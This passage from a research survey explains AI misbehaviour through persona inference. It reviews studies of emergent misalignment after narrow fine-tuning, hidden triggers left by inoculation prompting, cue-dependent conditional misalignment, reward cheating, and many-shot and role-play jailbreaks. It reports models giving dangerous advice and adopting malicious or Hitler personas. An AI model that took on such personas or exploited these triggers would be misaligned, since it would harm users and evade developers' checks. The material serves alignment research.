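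The English direction worked better across languages than its threshold did. Yoo and colleagues steered the model in nine languages while using a jailbreak that told it to play an amoral chatbot. Strong steering towards the Assistant cut the rate of harmful help from 51 to 23 per cent. Steering away from the Assistant along a language's own direction produced only 2.1 percentage points more harmful help than steering along the English one. Developers may therefore be able to reuse the English direction, but would need to set the threshold for each language.

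No native speakers checked the translations. The model also fully adopted a role in only 38 per cent of answers in the languages with the least text, compared with 82 per cent in those with the most, so some of the difference between axes could come from weaker role-playing.

### A role can keep part of the Assistant

The gating formula treats characters as alternatives, so a higher probability for a pirate means a lower one for the Assistant. But a model that speaks as a pirate could also be simulating an Assistant pretending to be a pirate.

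*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared features inside Gemma 3 4B in three settings: answering as the default Assistant, playing one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog), and writing a story with characters. Across three layers, 98 of the selected features were clearly active in both the Assistant and role-play settings, but only 12 in both the Assistant and story settings. In the two later layers, features that bring out the Assistant's traits were active during role-play but not in stories. Strengthening some features in the earliest layer could also make the Assistant replace a character that had already replied.

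The role-play prompts mostly contained the same user messages as the Assistant prompts, while the story prompts did not, so some of the overlap may come from the shared text. Danilov and colleagues filtered out features that depended on the wording of the instructions, but this would not remove the effect of similar conversations. They found only five features that bring out the Assistant in the middle layer and two in the latest layer, which is little evidence for a general rule.

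If the finding holds, assigning a role may add new traits to the Assistant, while telling a story replaces it. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model acting as the Assistant at first assigns unusually low probability to text written in another role, and that this probability rises as more of the text appears. This fits a model that starts with a strong prior for the Assistant and updates it, but the probability would also rise if the model only adapted to the new style.

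### Evidence from text instead of reward

A meta-trained agent and a language model can follow the same formula but rely on very different evidence. When the robot goes left and gets no reward, the missing reward is evidence about where the goal is, but when a language model replies as a narcissist, the conversation may contain no evidence about whether it should have. If the user objects, the objection is more text from which to infer who is speaking. Post-training uses rewards, but they change the weights before the conversation begins.

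A model's earlier replies, unlike the robot's own steps, do indicate which character is speaking, so a single uncharacteristic reply can make another more likely. In a many-shot jailbreak, the user exploits this by writing the Assistant's replies in advance.

A model can correctly infer a persona from its prompt and still depart from the character its developers wanted. After 128 narcissistic answers, for example, a narcissist may well be the most probable speaker. Better inference would not prevent the model from continuing as one, because the evidence in the prompt supports that persona. The developers would have to give the Assistant a stronger prior or teach the model that a user can invent its earlier replies.

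## 2025–2026: personas that appear in the wrong context

A hostile persona can also appear in a conversation that gives no reason for it. In some cases, training has changed the weights so that the persona is likely before the user types anything. In others, the weights have not changed, and the model infers the wrong character from something in its prompt.

### Narrow training with broad effects

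In 2025, Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for help with Python code. In this dataset, the assistant answered with insecure code without saying that it was insecure. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 per cent of its answers to the test questions were misaligned, and 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

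Models trained on either of two control datasets stayed aligned. One dataset contained secure answers to the same requests. The other contained the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the broad change, which seems to depend on what the code implies about its author.

Marks and colleagues explain both results with the persona selection model, in which training favours the characters most likely to have written the training answers. Suppose a helpful assistant leaves a security hole by mistake in one program in 100, while a malicious one leaves a hole on purpose in half of its programs. Each insecure answer multiplies the odds of the malicious character by 50, so four of them outweigh prior odds of a million to one against it. If the user has asked for a security hole,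 both characters provide it almost every time. Each answer then multiplies the odds by a number close to 1, and even thousands of such answers are hardly any evidence of malice.

A third character, malicious when it writes code and helpful otherwise, fits the insecure answers just as well. The training data does not distinguish it from a character that is malicious everywhere, just as the rewards in goal misgeneralization did not distinguish between two goals. Dubiński and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning produces the broadly malicious character by default.

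A wrong prior fits emergent misalignment better than the other three ways gating can fail. An ordinary question contains no evidence that the speaker is malicious, so the model must have given a malicious character too much weight from the start.

### Persona features inside the network

Leakage from a malicious character could produce the same behaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) examined GPT-4o's internals, and their results make leakage less likely.

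Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects also made it broadly misaligned, so the effect is not limited to code. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded wrong answers. The model had no malicious answers to copy in that case, because a reward is a single number.

To find a cause, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data and steered the model with each one. Ten of these affected misaligned answers the most. The strongest, which the researchers call the *toxic persona* feature, activates on the words of morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing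 it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm.

In the datasets they examined, the rise in this feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. Some of the o3-mini models also named another character in their reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona. If the network gave the toxic character a low probability but its answers still reflected that character's values, we would expect the feature's activation to stay low. The rise is evidence against this explanation, but not proof, because the feature may track the tone of the answer instead of the network's estimate of who is speaking.

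The feature also became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers to the test questions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25 per cent of the data was bad for health advice, and 75 per cent for code. The prior can therefore shift well before ordinary tests detect it, as in the questionnaire experiments.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that fine-tuning does not create a general evil persona. In each model before fine-tuning, they measured how far the activations for 822 test questions lay from the average activation for the training data. The farther away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. When, instead of fine-tuning the models, they told them to act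 evil, the average correlation was −0.08, and when they showed them eight evil answers, it was 0.43. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning predict how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers will be.

These results fit a persona that becomes more probable as a conversation becomes more similar to the training data, and they rule out a model that is equally malicious everywhere. The contrast with prompted personas is less clear than the averages suggest, because the average of −0.08 comes from four models whose correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69.

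Fine-tuning can also damage the characters themselves, which is not one of the four failures. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models fill in a moral questionnaire as 100 different personas. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest rating 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 73 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, so its characters had lost much of their nuance. However, the figure was 48 per cent after training on secure code, so harmless fine-tuning could account for about half of the change.

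### Asking for the bad behaviour in training

If an insecure answer is evidence of malice only when nobody asked for it, a developer can remove that evidence by asking for the insecure answer during training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed this idea into a method in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use.

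Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added an instruction during fine-tuning that the model always speaks Spanish, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. A single instruction that described the model as malicious also nearly eliminated emergent misalignment for three datasets, including insecure code, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

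The instruction has to account for the behaviour. An instruction that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention the coding errors did not help. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a small model that Alice writes in capitals and Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was Bob then protected it against learning Spanish about as well as an instruction that mentioned Spanish, though the name Alice worked less well against capitals. A name can therefore replace a description if the model has learned what the character is like.

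Marks and colleagues compare the method to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully. Tan and colleagues say that the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change. Both explanations fit the gating formula, in which the instruction is part of the context D and accounts for the bad answers, so the prior does not have to change. But the method then relies on gating, since the model keeps the behaviour and should show it only when the instruction is present.

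### Behaviour confined to incidental cues

Dubiński and colleagues tested how well such behaviour stays confined. They studied inoculation and two simpler remedies: mixing the bad data with good data, and training on good data afterwards. All three can leave *conditional misalignment*, emergent misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains cues resembling the training data.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on one dataset of recipes in which 20 per cent were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers gave the same questions a sea theme, it gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to a question about boredom on a fishing trip, 4.3 per cent to one about quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4 per cent to one about guests for a seafood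 dinner.

The effect was larger when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In all these mixtures, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 per cent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned on the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, the rates rose to 22.3 and 31.2 per cent with 20 per cent insecure code, and to 25.0 and 43.3 per cent with 90 per cent insecure code, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

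Diluting the bad data protected GPT-4o very little once the cue was present, and Bayes' rule suggests why. Let s be the share of bad data, and suppose that every bad example has the code format but only one good example in 100 does. The probability that an example in the code format is bad is then

$$\frac{s}{s+0.01\,(1-s)}$$

This is 0.999 when s is 90 per cent, 0.96 when it is 20 per cent and 0.84 when it is 5 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers in the code format even after training on a mixture with 5 per cent insecure code.

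Both the code format and fish predicted bad answers in the training data. Mixed data can therefore confine a behaviour, but only to inputs with whatever feature separated the bad examples from the good ones. The developer did not choose that feature and may not know what it is.

This is a case of misread evidence. The model gives the malicious character almost no probability until a cue appears, such as a format or a mention of the sea, which it treats as a sign of malice. This classification is uncertain because the misreading comes from the model's weights, so one could also describe it as a wrong prior for one kind of conversation.

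In *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) tested the explanation by breaking the link between cue and behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on bad advice and added benign examples equal to 20 per cent of the dataset. In the main version, they took sentences describing the user's situation from the bad-advice prompts and attached them to benign requests, leaving the good answers unchanged. The table shows the percentage of answers that were misaligned when general questions came with a sentence about a situation from the training subject.

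| Benign examples added | Security advice | Legal advice | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| Half replaced by plain duplicates | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| Half replaced by duplicates with an everyday situation | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Half replaced by duplicates with a situation from the bad data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Plain duplicates did not help, so the improvement came from the added sentences. The models still gave bad advice more than 90 per cent of the time when a user asked for advice on the training subject. They had apparently learned to respond to the request and ignore the setting. The method covers only cues that occur in the training prompts, and Mai and Kaczér tested it on a single model.

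### What later training leaves behind

Training on good data afterwards works better than mixing it in. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced an emergently misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

Dubiński and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 10,000 helpful conversations and then tested it with the code format. It gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time, ten times the rate without the format. The ratio rests on small counts, roughly ten misaligned answers against one, in samples of 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three models. The later training had removed nearly all of the problem, but what remained is easy to miss, because a developer who happened to use the right cue and sampled 100 answers would see no misaligned ones about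 two times in three.

Far more misalignment survived in a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which Dubiński and colleagues summarise. A model learned to cheat for reward in a realistic reinforcement-learning setup and became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then reduced misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent.

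This looks most like a wrong prior that safety training corrected in chats but not in agentic tasks. This classification is the least certain of the set, because an agentic task may also act as a cue, as the code format did, by resembling the tasks on which the model learned to cheat. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need agentic tests that look nothing like those tasks. In either case, the model's good behaviour in chats was poor evidence that it would behave well in agentic tasks.

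### Triggers in inoculated models

If an inoculated model ties its bad behaviour to an instruction, that instruction should bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues cite a small experiment by Bejjani in which the instructions that protected best in training also triggered the bad behaviour most strongly afterwards. A developer could accept this if nothing else triggered the behaviour.

Other instructions do, however. Tan and colleagues had already found that a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code became misaligned when they told it that it writes secure code. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from similar models by instructing them to be honest or to seek the truth. The same instructions did not produce misaligned answers from the original GPT-4.1 or from versions trained on secure code. The control in which users ask for insecure code for teaching had the same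 weakness. When a question was framed as a similar teaching request, GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o.

In a more extreme test, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. They inoculated the model with an instruction about playing unexpected characters. This failed in one of ten training runs. In the other nine, the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler when they saw the format without the instruction, while models without inoculation did so 31 per cent of the time. With the instruction, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. Some instructions with the opposite meaning also worked as triggers. The results varied widely between training runs. A harmless instruction about role-play had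 no effect on some models but made others call themselves Hitler in 90 per cent of answers.

This is the clearest case of misread evidence. An instruction not to play strange characters should make such characters less likely, but the models seem to have responded to its resemblance to the training instruction, as if the "not" were absent.

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) gave inoculated Qwen2.5 models a range of instructions and recorded the activations just before each answer. Instructions brought back more misalignment when these activations were closer to the model's average on the inoculated training examples, with rank correlations of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The similarity of the instructions as texts, measured with a separate network, correlated less strongly with misalignment,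 at 0.67 and 0.51.

Kwon and colleagues found that when a harmless instruction acts as a trigger, the network's state resembles its state in training, as if the network had misclassified the current context as the training one. This is close to the second measurement needed to tell misread evidence from leakage. However, the evidence is only correlational, and they used the layer with the highest correlation.

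Dubiński and colleagues found two changes to the training data that weaken the triggers. One is to train *on-policy*, which means training on answers the model wrote itself. They trained models on trivia questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, then asked them unrelated questions. With the same instruction present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 per cent after training on answers from Qwen3 32B. On-policy training also removed the effect of a harmless instruction and of one with the opposite meaning, but it did not help Qwen3 32B in a similar comparison.

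The other change is to include reasoning in the training answers, where the model can explain that the user wants a wrong answer. With DeepSeek-V3.1, this lowered the rate from 18.4 to 3.1 per cent. But the rate still fell to 6.3 per cent when the researchers deleted the reasoning, leaving only empty reasoning markers and the final answers, so the explanations account for a small part of the improvement.

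These two changes may help explain why inoculation has worked well at Anthropic, which has begun to use it in training Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in on-policy training that included reasoning. They tested the models without the inoculating instruction, so their figures do not measure how strongly that instruction had come to trigger misalignment.

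Another approach is to tie the behaviour to a specially learned label. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), cues resembling the training instructions still raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to as much as 0.51. Ordinary synonyms for the label often worked as triggers too. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a label that is harder to imitate. None of 1,040 typed prompts put a Qwen model in the internal state that the label produces. The method worked well against one kind of cheating for reward, but it failed to contain harassment or agreement with users' wrong answers.

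### Harmful examples in the prompt

Afonin and colleagues showed that narrow examples of harmful answers in a prompt can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, without any fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between safety and following the context, and that they found the effect was stronger when the model was instructed to put the context first.

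But a prompt can contain harmful text for many reasons. Liu and colleagues kept the text the same and changed how they presented it. Each prompt contained eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports. One version presented the advice as demonstrations, with a user's question before each answer, and the other presented it as documents to consult. They used ten sets of advice for each subject and asked 64 general questions with each set.

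A preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1 per cent of the time when given documents. With demonstrations, the rate was 30.0 percentage points higher for finance and 31.6 points higher for sports. The gap was still at least 27 points when the researchers left out every question close to money, physical danger, medicine or crime, so the model was not just repeating advice on the same subject.

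A further test with the financial advice helps to separate the layout from the invitation to continue.

| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned answers, per cent |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0 |
| Record of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| Record, with a request to continue in the same way | 52.3 |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same way | 68.0 |

A request to continue harmless advice in the same way produced no misaligned answers. The effect therefore depends on both harmful content and a reason to continue it.

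The source of the text mattered for some models. When asked to continue, xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2 per cent of the time for finance and 19.0 per cent for sports if the harmful advice appeared as the assistant's earlier messages, but less than 2 per cent if it appeared as the output of a software tool. In the same test, Gemini followed the advice about equally often in both cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had shown no gap between demonstrations and documents.

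The most likely failure is again that the model misreads the evidence. As in a many-shot jailbreak, someone else wrote the assistant's earlier answers. A model that takes them as its own makes much the same error as an agent that mistakes its own actions for an expert's. A weak prior for the Assistant could have the same effect. The models without a gap may have a stronger prior or keep better track of who wrote what. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model may simply be obeying when the prompt explicitly asks it to continue.

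In Gemini, the finance effect was strongest with two to eight examples and faded in longer prompts as the model refused more often. The belief-dynamics equation would not predict this pattern. A long series of reckless answers may make the harm easier to recognise.

Leakage is unlikely here because a better cue removed the effect. In four tests with requests to continue, 40 to 56 per cent of Gemini's answers were misaligned. The researchers then added a system message, which outranks the user's instructions, to mark the harmful text as untrusted evidence. With this message, each test produced 105 answers, none of them misaligned. Some of the improvement may still come from the message's higher rank, which gave the model a reason to ignore the request to continue.
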